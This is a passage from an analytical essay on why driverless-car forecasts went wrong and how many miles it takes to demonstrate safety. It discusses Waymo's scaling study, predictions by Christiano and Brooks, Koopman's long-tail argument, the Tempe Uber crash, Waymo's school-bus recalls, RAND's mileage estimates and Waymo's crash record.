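The 2025 scaling study by Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo avoids many of these problems because no safety driver decides what counts as an error, and the researchers control the model, the data and the compute. Their models receive five seconds of traffic history and predict the next eleven seconds of movement for up to eight road users at once. Each model divides movement into small steps and assigns a probability to every possible next step. The training loss is high when the model assigned a low probability to the step a road user took.

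The researchers wanted to know how the loss falls as compute grows, and how best to divide the compute between a larger model and more examples. They set seven compute budgets and trained models of different sizes within each, for a total of 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Within a budget, a larger model can be trained on fewer examples. The loss is therefore high for both very small and very large models, and the best model for the budget is the size in between where the loss is lowest.

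With C for compute, they found:

best model size ∝ C^0.63

best number of examples ∝ C^0.44

With ten times the compute, then, a developer should make the model about 4.3 times larger and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. These exponents are useful for planning a training run, but they describe how to spend compute and not how fast the errors fall. The errors follow a different curve:

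L(C) = a·C^b + L∞

Here L is the loss of the best model at each budget, b is negative, and L∞ is the floor that the curve approaches as compute grows.

Extrapolation can overestimate progress when the loss has a floor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss is 1.0, the floor is 0.5, and each tenfold increase in compute removes a third of the loss above the floor. The first increase reduces the loss to 0.83. A forecaster who sees only that step and fits a power law without a floor will predict a loss of 0.58 after two more increases, but the actual loss will be 0.65. The gap widens with further increases because the forecaster's curve approaches zero, while the actual loss can't fall below 0.5.

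Baniodeh and colleagues are cautious about extrapolating their curves. Their budgets span a little more than two orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while the best-known power law for language models held over seven. They report that a parabola fits the distance between predicted and actual paths better than a power law does, but they plot the power law as the simpler hypothesis. They leave it to larger studies to establish whether any law holds for driving performance. Forecasts have to extend beyond the measured range, where two curves that agree closely within it can diverge.

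Even an exact law for average error would not give a date, because it doesn't predict how fast compute and data will grow. The average also mostly reflects ordinary driving. The researchers point out that most of their data consists of less interesting behaviour, such as going straight. If one kind of situation makes up one example in 10,000 and has ten times the usual error, eliminating that error would lower the average by only about 0.1%, even though it might make the car much safer. Nobody has established what average error, or loss, a car must reach before it can do without a driver, and the disengagement series lacks such a threshold too.

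The study gives some support to Musk's view that companies can learn from large amounts of cheaply collected driving. Models trained only on the movements of other road users could predict how a person would drive Waymo's own car. Ten miles of observing others were as useful as two to three miles of recorded human driving in that car. However, all the data came from Waymo's vehicles and sensors, so the ratio could be worse for another company's fleet. The ratio also doesn't show how much of either kind of data a driverless car needs.

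### How the dissenters did

The executives' dates were not the only forecasts on offer, and several people who disagreed with the prevailing mood put numbers on their views.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was more hopeful than the specialists he knew. Early in 2016 he began betting at even odds that driverless ride-hailing would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets, and in April 2016 he put the probability at 60%. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours studying the field. He reasoned that seven years is a long time and that people are too confident when they extrapolate from a technology's current limitations. By 2018 his estimate had fallen below 50%, and in July 2023 he lost the bets.

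Christiano's dozen bets were all on the same question, so they amount to one forecast and one mistake. His 60% estimate wasn't extreme, since it left a 40% chance of what actually happened. Looking back, he thought 30–40% would have been reasonable on the evidence he had, and 10% about as unreasonable as 60%. A single outcome favours the lower numbers but can't show which was best.

Some people bet against Christiano, and most of the people he consulted thought 50% was too high. The three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. This is a small, informal sample that Christiano described seven years later, but it suggests that the engineers did not share the executives' confidence. If so, the missed dates are weaker evidence that experts in general misjudged the problem.

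In a second forecast, made in 2023, Christiano gave a median of about two and a half years until the public could hail a driverless car in ten of the 50 largest US cities, or roughly January 2026. Waymo reached about ten cities by March. The exact count depends on whether one includes Orlando, which is not among the 50 largest cities by population, and San José, which is among them but is part of Waymo's Bay Area service. His forecast was close on any reasonable count, while the original bets were about two years and eight months too early.

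Brooks took the opposite side. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, most of them in the form "no earlier than" a given year, and he has scored them every January since. These are the ones that bear most directly on driverless taxis:

| Event | No earlier than | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major city, with fixed stops | 2021 | Waymo opened in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020; Brooks does not count services with remote help |
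| The same in ten major cities, with the cars also used with drivers at other times | 2025 | Waymo reached about ten cities in March 2026, without the dual use |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo was in 15 cities |
| Driverless taxis in one major city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points | 2032 | Waymo appeared to offer this in San Francisco by 2024; Brooks disputes it |

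The ten-city date was a good forecast, far better than any Musk or Zimmer made. The 50-city date also looks likely to hold, since it would be wrong only if Waymo more than tripled its number of cities during 2027.

A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date fails only if the event comes early, so it counts as correct even if the event never happens. Brooks predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share was only 8.9% in the third quarter of 2024, so his prediction will count as correct, even though he admits that he was "way too optimistic".

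Brooks's date for flexible pick-up is therefore the most informative one, because it could have been too late, which is the error a sceptic is likely to make. On a plain reading, it was eight years too late. Besides objecting to the remote help, Brooks says the service is less flexible than it looks. He took two dozen Waymo rides in 2025 and complains that the car chooses where to collect him and rarely drops him at his door. This complaint is fair, because he had specified "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off. But a service that stops a short walk from home is much closer to what he described than to the fixed, bus-like stops he expected first.

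Urmson's second forecast may have been the best of all. By June 2019 he had left Google and was running Aurora, a self-driving software company. Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* relays an interview in which he expected "a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles" within five years, and driverless cars everywhere in about 30 to 50 years. In May 2024 Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week. At the number of rides per car it achieved in early 2026, Waymo would have needed about 300 cars for that, so the near-term part of his forecast came true on time.

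Brooks cited Urmson's estimate of 30 to 50 years as a reality check because Urmson had spent more than ten years building self-driving cars and was no "grumpy old professor". Neither man published a fitted curve to support his dates. Both distinguished the arrival of a few driverless cars from their spread across the country, which they expected to take decades.

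## Why did rare situations hold back systems that usually worked?

Engineers who built these cars usually blame the long tail, the very many situations that each come up rarely. A car can handle everything it meets in an ordinary week and still be unsafe, because it will eventually meet one of these situations. More testing and more data should help, but how much depends on how many kinds of rare situation there are and how far lessons from one carry over to others.

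### Why fixing failures may not help

Philip Koopman has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a talk at a NASA workshop, he imagined a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Its developers test it for a billion miles, see about 1,000 surprises, and fix the cause of each one. How much safer the car becomes depends on whether the surprises come from 100 kinds of situation or from 100,000.

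| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of any kind | 1 million | 1 million |
| Miles between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | All 100, about ten times each | About 1,000, nearly all of them once |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Almost no surprises left, if every fix works | 1.01 million |

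With 100,000 kinds of rare situation, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand successful repairs make the car 1% better. Both cars start with the same failure rate, so a chart of miles per failure wouldn't show the difference between them.

The developers could tell the cars apart by counting repeats. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next event will be of a kind nobody has seen yet:

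chance that the next event is new ≈ (number of events whose kind has appeared exactly once) ÷ (total number of events)

Leaving out each event in turn shows why this works. The omitted event would be new to someone who had seen all the others only if its kind appears once in the whole record.

Suppose a test fleet logs 20 failures. Eight happened in construction zones, four happened behind double-parked trucks, and the other eight each happened in a different situation. Dividing those eight one-off failures by the total of 20 gives about a 40% chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. Even if the engineers permanently fix all ten kinds seen so far, about 40% of failures will remain, and the cars will drive only about 2.5 times as far between failures. In Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be one-offs, so the chance that the next is new would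 be 99%.

His two cars are extremes, and his slide about the real world has a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". A more realistic car might get half its surprises from 50 common kinds and half from 50,000 rare ones. A billion miles would let the engineers fix all the common kinds and double the distance between surprises to two million miles. After that, progress would almost stop. A forecaster who saw only the first half of the record would expect the rapid improvement to continue. This may be part of the reason Cruise's disengagement record improved more slowly after 2016.

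In a 2018 blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman concluded that developers might never reach acceptable safety by driving the cars and fixing the failures that occur. A car would also need to stay safe in situations it has never encountered, which requires it to detect that a situation is new.

The weak point of this argument is that it's unclear what counts as one "kind" of failure. Koopman's slides describe perception software that missed a person next to a light pole and another road user in front of a dark vehicle. These count as one kind of failure if a single repair fixes both, and otherwise as two. The length of the tail therefore depends on the software as well as on what happens on the road.

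### The march of nines

In an October 2025 interview, Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, recalled riding in an early Waymo car around 2014. It drove him around Palo Alto perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. But one perfect ride is weak evidence of that, because a car that fails one ride in ten will give a perfect ride almost as often as a car that fails one in ten thousand.

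Karpathy described the remaining work as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and a developer then needs the second, third, fourth and fifth. He said "every single nine is a constant amount of work", and guessed that Tesla had gone through two or three nines in his five years there.

Karpathy said that each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, but people often misquote him as saying that each nine takes as much work as all the earlier ones together. If the first nine takes one unit of work, five nines take five units on Karpathy's account and sixteen on the misquoted one. The difference matters to forecasters because constant work per nine means that a team of fixed size cuts its failure rate tenfold at regular intervals, which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Under the misquoted version, each nine after the second takes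 that team twice as long as the one before.

Gaining two or three nines of reliability in five years means gaining one every 20 to 30 months. The disengagement records show a similar or slower pace. Cruise gained almost two nines between September 2016 and 2020, and Waymo gained about 1.4 between 2015 and 2020.

Karpathy's rule lets us estimate when the 2014 car would have reached a target reliability. Suppose it completed 90% of its ten-mile drives without a serious error, and the target was one such error per 165,000 miles, the distance between human crashes used earlier. That target is one error in 16,500 drives, or about 4.2 nines. The car started with one nine, so it needed 3.2 more. At Tesla's pace, that would have taken between five and eight years, or until sometime between 2019 and 2022. Waymo opened to the public within that range, in October 2020.

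This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody outside Waymo knows how many nines of reliability the 2014 car had, and each extra nine would make the predicted date about two years earlier. The calculation also assumes that Waymo's car improved at Tesla's pace. It does show that the march of nines is itself a trend extrapolation, which would have given people who had just had a perfect ride a reason for caution.

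The reliability that self-driving cars need is as uncertain as the reliability they started with. Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels edge-case data for its clients, told Tech Brew (2026) that many executives would be comfortable with 99.9%, but that carmakers have learned they need closer to 99.997%. Going from 99.9% to 99.997% means cutting failures 33-fold, which adds about one and a half nines. Neither percentage means much without a unit. A 99.997% success rate means one failure every 33,000 miles if it is measured per mile, but one every 330,000 miles if it is measured per ten-mile trip.

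### What a nine costs in data

Karpathy counted the amount of work, but a similar calculation is possible for data. Under the simple scaling law, in which error falls as N^(−β) and N is the amount of data, cutting the error tenfold takes 10^(1/β) times as much data. The table also shows how long this would take if a developer's data doubled every year.

| β | Data needed for one more nine | Years, if data double yearly |
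|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 times as much | 6.6 |
| 0.3 | About 2,150 times as much | 11.1 |
| 0.25 | 10,000 times as much | 13.3 |

Even the most favourable row is based on exponential growth and a higher exponent than the roughly 0.3 that Hestness and colleagues measured for image classification. Waymo's total driverless mileage passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The total more than doubled over the next year. But if the fleet kept driving at its mid-2026 pace, it would need about 134 years to multiply that total by 100.

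The scaling law and the long tail are closely related. Suppose a car handles every kind of situation it met in training and fails on every kind it didn't. Rank the kinds from the most common to the rarest, and suppose that the kind at rank k occurs with a probability proportional to k^(−α), where α is greater than 1. After N training examples, the car will have met most kinds down to a rank of about N^(1/α). The rarer kinds account for the failures that remain:

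failure rate ∝ N^(−(α−1)/α)

This is a scaling law with exponent β = (α−1)/α. If α is 2, β is 0.5, and cutting the error rate tenfold takes 100 times the data. If α is 4/3, rare kinds of situations make up more of the total, so β falls to 0.25 and the same improvement takes 10,000 times the data.

Mobileye's *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail* reaches a similar conclusion from a simplified model. Mobileye, which develops driving systems, adds that many situations have several acceptable responses, which makes learning harder because two good drivers may give the software different examples to copy. The company conjectures that deep neural networks would scale even worse than its model implies.

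Even in the table's favourable row, each nine of reliability takes 6.6 years, about three or four times as long as Karpathy's estimate for Tesla. Tesla's data may have grown faster than the table assumes, but developers can also improve a car in ways this model leaves out.

Developers can choose data that covers more rare situations. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, argues in George and Dolgov (2024), *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver*, that counting miles is not enough, because the model must learn about the rare cases that matter. Waymo can turn one odd event into thousands of simulated variations, and by August 2024 it had driven tens of billions of miles in simulation. Koopman objects in his slides that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". Dolgov answers that Waymo also generates scenes unlike any its cars have encountered. The software can train on these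 scenes, but he acknowledges that Waymo must also know how often they occur in reality, which is hard to measure for events nobody has observed.

Better designs and sensors can lower the error for the same amount of data. Developers can also avoid a problem by limiting where and in what conditions their cars drive. When Waymo found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather limits and changed its maps while it worked on a repair, according to a 2026 NHTSA recall notice.

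Other omissions make the simple model too optimistic. It assumes that error can keep falling toward zero, although Baniodeh and colleagues found a floor in Waymo's own data. It treats all errors alike, but cutting average error tenfold may reduce serious failures by much less. It also assumes that surprises happen one at a time, but the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 stalled hundreds of Waymo's cars at once, as Yoshida describes in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*

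### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian, as she crossed a lit road away from any crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's own experimental software, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board reported on its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

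The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, Smart Cities Dive reports, but the software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before. In the 4.4 seconds between, it kept changing its classification of her. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains why this mattered:

- When the software classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, it predicted that she would travel in the neighbouring lane in the same direction as the car.
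- When it classified her as an unknown object, it predicted that she would stay still.
- Every change created a new object in the software's records and discarded her earlier positions, so the software could not calculate that she was moving into the car's path.

Uber's software could not classify the woman its car killed as a pedestrian, because it reserved that label for people near a crosswalk. Streetsblog USA's *Uber's software flaws led to fatal crash* (2019) quotes investigators, who found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The car's operator braked about a second after the collision.

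People often cross roads away from crosswalks, so this crash is poor evidence that good software fails because there are always more strange events. Koopman told the NASA workshop that same year that developers should expect pedestrians in the road. He also thought it wrong to blame immature technology for failing in a test, and said the lesson was to make sure the safety driver is paying attention.

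The crash does support his view that a car must cope with things it can't identify. A car that kept track of an unidentified object moving towards its lane could have braked without deciding whether the object was a person or a bicycle. The same fix would handle many kinds of surprise, including ones the car's designers had never listed.

### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop sign. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. It noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

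NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. The software had long had a feature that moves the car out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

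Waymo believed that its software repair had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), but the violations continued. The Austin school district had listed 19 of them in a letter and wanted Waymo to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, had written to Waymo about the letter and asked whether the company would do so. Waymo declined. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

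One of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop signs. These are preliminary findings from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally.

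In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents came after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. The repair may have helped despite the timing of the incidents, because the fault was widespread for about two months before the repair, while the period NHTSA examined after it covers nearly a year. Even if the repair had cut the rate by two-thirds, most incidents could still have come afterwards.

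It is also unclear whether Waymo's cars are worse than people at this. Austin has recorded thousands of such violations in a school year, and School Bus Fleet reports that human drivers committed the vast majority. A fair comparison would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered.

School buses are common, and Tech Brew observes that many robotaxi mishaps involve situations too common to count as edge cases. Koopman disagrees. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he defines an edge case as anything under-represented in a system's training data, however common it is on the road. He adds that any mistake a car makes without an equipment fault is, by definition, the result of an edge case. But if every such mistake counts as an edge case, none can be evidence against the long-tail account.

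His examples are more persuasive than his definition. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign and a construction worker holding a portable one look alike, but a driver should treat them differently. A driver must obey the stop sign on a school bus when it is extended but can ignore it when it is folded. The number of ordinary objects is manageable, but they combine in an enormous number of ways that change what a driver should do.

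This explanation only partly fits the first school-bus fault. The fault arose because an existing feature interacted badly with a new prediction method, a familiar problem in complicated software, and not because Waymo had failed to account for school buses. This suggests that progress can also stall because an update that removes some failures may add others. Koopman's arithmetic is too optimistic in this respect, since it assumes that every repair works and harms nothing else.

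Construction zones show how long a known problem can last. The companies reported them in their early test filings, and in 2026 NHTSA announced a recall because Waymo's software might enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. California's freeway ban in November followed more failures of the same kind.

### Do broadly trained models shorten the tail?

Dwarkesh Patel's main objection, when he interviewed Karpathy, was that much of the lost decade went into building reliable perception and enough common sense to handle slightly unfamiliar scenes. Models trained on huge amounts of text and images now come with much of that ability. A person waving cars down the road need not be a special case if the model can already interpret the gesture.

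In Koopman's terms, broad training merges many kinds of surprise into one. If each repair to his car with 100,000 kinds of surprise also fixed 99 related kinds, the surprises would fall into 1,000 groups, and a billion miles of testing would reveal about 63% of those groups. After the repairs, the car would go 2.7 million miles between surprises rather than 1.01 million. If each repair also fixed 999 related kinds, the car would be as easy to perfect as the one with only 100 kinds.

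The argument therefore depends on how widely a repair generalises, and the evidence is mixed. Dolgov reported in 2024 that larger models generalise better, and that Waymo was combining its driving models with models trained on images and language. Karpathy told Patel that he didn't know how much such models provide without extra work, and that they still have many gaps. Koopman worries that retraining may fail to remove a recurring fault from a system that learned all its behaviour from examples. He cites a *Wired* report that Austin's school district tried without success to help Waymo train its cars to stop for buses. He thinks that catching enough edge cases is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all.

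#### Waymo's dispute with its rivals

In August 2026, Waymo argued publicly that better AI offers no shortcut to driverless cars. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of the end-to-end systems Waymo was criticising. In these systems, one neural network turns raw sensor data into steering commands, and the companies claim the systems can reason in a humanlike way. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found they could not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. He said even the best models still hallucinate, and a car on the road can't try again.

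The two sides are closer than this sounds. Dolgov had already called the end-to-end concept "very, very valid" and said it could produce a great demonstration almost immediately. He thinks the hard problems lie in the last 0.0001%, and that developers need simulation, evaluation and further safeguards to deal with them. Waymo also insists on lidar, radar and detailed maps. In its training experiments, visibility was far better with all the sensors combined. This directly challenges Tesla's reliance on cameras, because a broadly trained model may recognise a strange object, but only if the sensors detect it.

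Axios points out that Waymo's preferred safety standards would favour Waymo, because it has the longest testing record. By contrast, Karpathy, who used to work at Tesla, expects the industry to end up looking more like Tesla, whose strategy he considers more scalable.

Tesla's record gives his view some support. Tesla went from removing its first safety monitors to running cars without them in seven cities in about ten months, while Waymo took about five years to go from its first public service to five cities. But if Tesla's cars had one dangerous surprise every million miles, they would have had only about two in all their unsupervised driving through the end of September. That is still too little driving to show much about how they handle rare situations.

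#### What new cities show

Waymo's expansion is better evidence that lessons carry over. In McKinsey's interview *'The inflection point has arrived'*, Waymo's chief product officer, Saswat Panigrahi, describes Phoenix and San Francisco as two extremes, because Phoenix has fast, wide roads and San Francisco has narrow streets full of cyclists and pedestrians. Waymo hoped that a car able to handle both would adapt quickly to cities in between. Panigrahi says this happened in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, with each launch faster than the last.

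His account comes from the company itself, but later events support it. In January 2026, Education Week (2026) listed Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando as places where Waymo planned to launch, and all four had service by the autumn. Waymo went from five cities to fifteen in ten months, which it could not have done if every city had required years of new learning, as the most pessimistic version of the long-tail argument implies.

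Waymo also expanded quickly partly because it had just raised a large sum and most of its new cities have warm weather. Its cars can still meet unfamiliar situations in a city after a quick launch. Austin and Atlanta, two of Panigrahi's examples of successful expansion, both later recorded school-bus violations. Education Week reports that Los Angeles, where Waymo has far more cars, had none on record. That may partly reflect how well each district watches for violations, since the Austin bus in the January case carried cameras that film passing cars.

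Rare problems also have little chance to appear in a new city. Fifty cars, each driving the fleet's average distance, would cover about 2.6 million miles a year, so a local problem that occurs once in ten million miles would take about four years to show up.

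## Why does proving safety take so many miles?

A driverless car may be safe long before anyone can show that it is. Waymo's test cars drove about 636,000 miles in California in 2016. At that pace, cars ten times as deadly as the average American driver would have killed someone only about once every 14 years, so a few years of testing without a death would have been almost no evidence that the cars were safe.

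In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), researchers at the American policy institute RAND, calculated how much driving would be enough to prove safety. Their benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles.

### Why 275 million miles is the minimum

Suppose a car kills people at a rate of R per mile. The chance that it drives one mile without a death is 1 − R, and the chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − R)^n. When R is tiny, this is very close to e^(−Rn). A company with a clean record wants to rule out every rate at which that record would have been a lucky accident. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below R, it needs enough miles that a car with rate R would have had only a 1 − C chance of avoiding a death:

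e^(−Rn) = 1 − C

n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ R

To reach 95% confidence, the company has to drive, without a single death, the distance over which human drivers average about three deaths, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

Because n is proportional to 1/R, each tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes ten times as many miles to demonstrate. A single death during testing, even one the car did nothing to cause, raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Passing this test shows only that a company's cars are no worse than average.

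Stronger claims take much longer. The table gives the mileages that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths, injuries and crashes, all at 95% confidence.

| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after a record with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
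| The rate is lower than the human rate, when it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row requires so many miles because random variation shrinks slowly relative to a count as the count grows. Researchers need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate a rate to within 20%. The mileage in the third row gives a car that really is 20% safer an 80% chance of passing the test. Its developers would need 5 billion miles if they accepted a 50% chance. For a car that is only 5% safer, an 80% chance requires 215 billion miles.

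People who quote the figure of 11 billion miles often leave out that it assumes a 20% improvement over human drivers. A bigger improvement takes far fewer miles to detect. If a car caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, about 580 million miles would give it a more than 80% chance of passing the same test.

### Why minor crashes can be compared sooner

Reported crashes are about 170 times as common as deaths, so a fleet can measure their rate with far less driving. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016) therefore suggested using crashes. Bishop read RAND's graph as requiring about a million miles, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. He argued that deaths should fall along with crashes because driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep crashes from killing people.

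His reasoning works if the remaining crashes are of the same kinds as before. But a car that avoided nearly every scrape and very occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian while driving fast would have a poor record on deaths despite crashing rarely.

Waymo had little choice but to start with less severe collisions. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators, which the company judged enough to detect moderate to large differences in how often such collisions occur. That is about 2% of the 275 million miles needed to draw conclusions about deaths. When Waymo opened its driverless service to the public that autumn, neither it nor any rival could have had statistical evidence about deaths.

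### New software, old miles

RAND's formula has a single R, so all n miles have to come from cars with the same failure rate. Developers update their software to change that rate, so strictly speaking, the count has to start again after each update.

Most of the car's behaviour stays the same, so discarding all the old miles would be too harsh, but there is no agreed rule for how many to keep. Insurers face a version of this problem when a fleet moves into a new operating domain. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) addresses that case.

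Waymo pools its driverless miles from all software releases because splitting them up would make the results less certain. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how many crashes the service has prevented so far, but the pooled results are weaker evidence about the next release or the new Ojai taxi, which Waymo launched in May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County*.

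An update caused the school-bus fault, and the repair was another update. The Straits Times reports that NHTSA's inquiry into the repair covers 2,895 cars. The miles Waymo drove before each update could not show whether that update was safe around school buses.

A developer can quickly detect some problems in a new release. Waymo drives more than four million miles a week, or about 17 million a month. At its current rate, it has 11 or 12 crashes with a reported injury each month, so a release that doubled that rate would probably stand out. Deaths are much harder to monitor, because even a release that killed people at ten times the human rate would have about a 15% chance of causing no deaths in its first month.

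### Substitutes for miles

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and would need other methods. They also warned that those methods might not establish safety before release.

Simulation can produce evidence about fatal crashes without waiting for them to happen. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its software for the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on simulated cars and people behaving like real ones. They also come only from crashes that humans caused, and software can fail in ways that humans don't. In Tempe, for example, Uber's car kept reclassifying the woman in front of it, a mistake that wouldn't appear in records of human crashes.

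When developers replay disengagements in simulation, the result depends on how they expect other drivers to react. If the simulated driver behind always brakes in time, developers will count some would-be crashes as near misses.

Engineers can stage a dangerous situation on a test track as often as they like, but they then need to decide what counts as good driving. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) rejects a comparison with human drivers at their worst, and Waymo's later tests of collision avoidance use a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. That is a tougher standard than the average driver, but it can miss what a careful driver does before a hazard appears. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to 6, faster than a human could have. Understanding AI's *Human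 drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) points out that it was drop-off time and that a 15 mph school zone began 40 feet away. A careful driver might already have slowed down, but a test that starts when the child appears measures only the car's reactions.

Staged tests also cover only situations that somebody thought to stage. In 2023 a car in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. In November 2025 a teenager climbed out of a moving Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona. The car ran over his foot, stopped, and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Cruise's car should have stayed where it was and Waymo's should have moved, so a simple rule about what to do after a collision would have failed in one of the two cases.

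A safety case combines evidence from all these methods into one argument. UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, describes what the argument for a driverless product should cover, but it doesn't set a required mileage or crash rate. The approach depends on the people who write the case to list the important hazards and judge the evidence honestly, although they usually work for the company that wants to launch. Waymo evaluates every new configuration against its acceptance criteria before release, but the August 2025 update still reached the road with the school-bus fault. After release, Waymo sensibly uses its crash record to check the safety case, but checking the death rate this way takes years.

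The last substitute is gradual release, in which a company starts with a few cars in an easy operating domain and expands if nothing goes badly wrong. Kalra and Paddock thought such pilot programmes might be essential. The approach relies on faults appearing while the fleet is still small, but rare faults may not, and some failures only become serious in a large fleet. In April 2026, cars from Baidu's taxi service, Apollo Go, suddenly stopped all over Wuhan, including on freeways. Understanding AI reports that this seems to have caused several crashes.

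The limits on a gradual release can also fail. In October 2025, before Waymo had cleared all its cars for freeways, a routing error sent an uncleared one onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane. About two minutes later, an SUV tried to drive around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

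### Waymo's crash record

Waymo is the only American company with enough published driverless mileage for a serious comparison with human drivers. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo bases its human benchmark on police-reported crashes on surface streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to account for unreported crashes.

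| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 1,020 | About 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 440 | About 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The ranges come from applying the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its own crash rates, to those counts. They account for chance variation in Waymo's count but treat the human benchmark as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger.

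Waymo's measured safety advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark. Its injury crash rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. Yet it reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and only 65% fewer in Los Angeles, mainly because the human rate it uses for San Francisco is 2.7 times the one it uses for Los Angeles.

Waymo's own researchers produced these comparisons. They published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and the company lets anyone download the data. The best outside check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, very close to the company's own figure, and 68%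 fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police.

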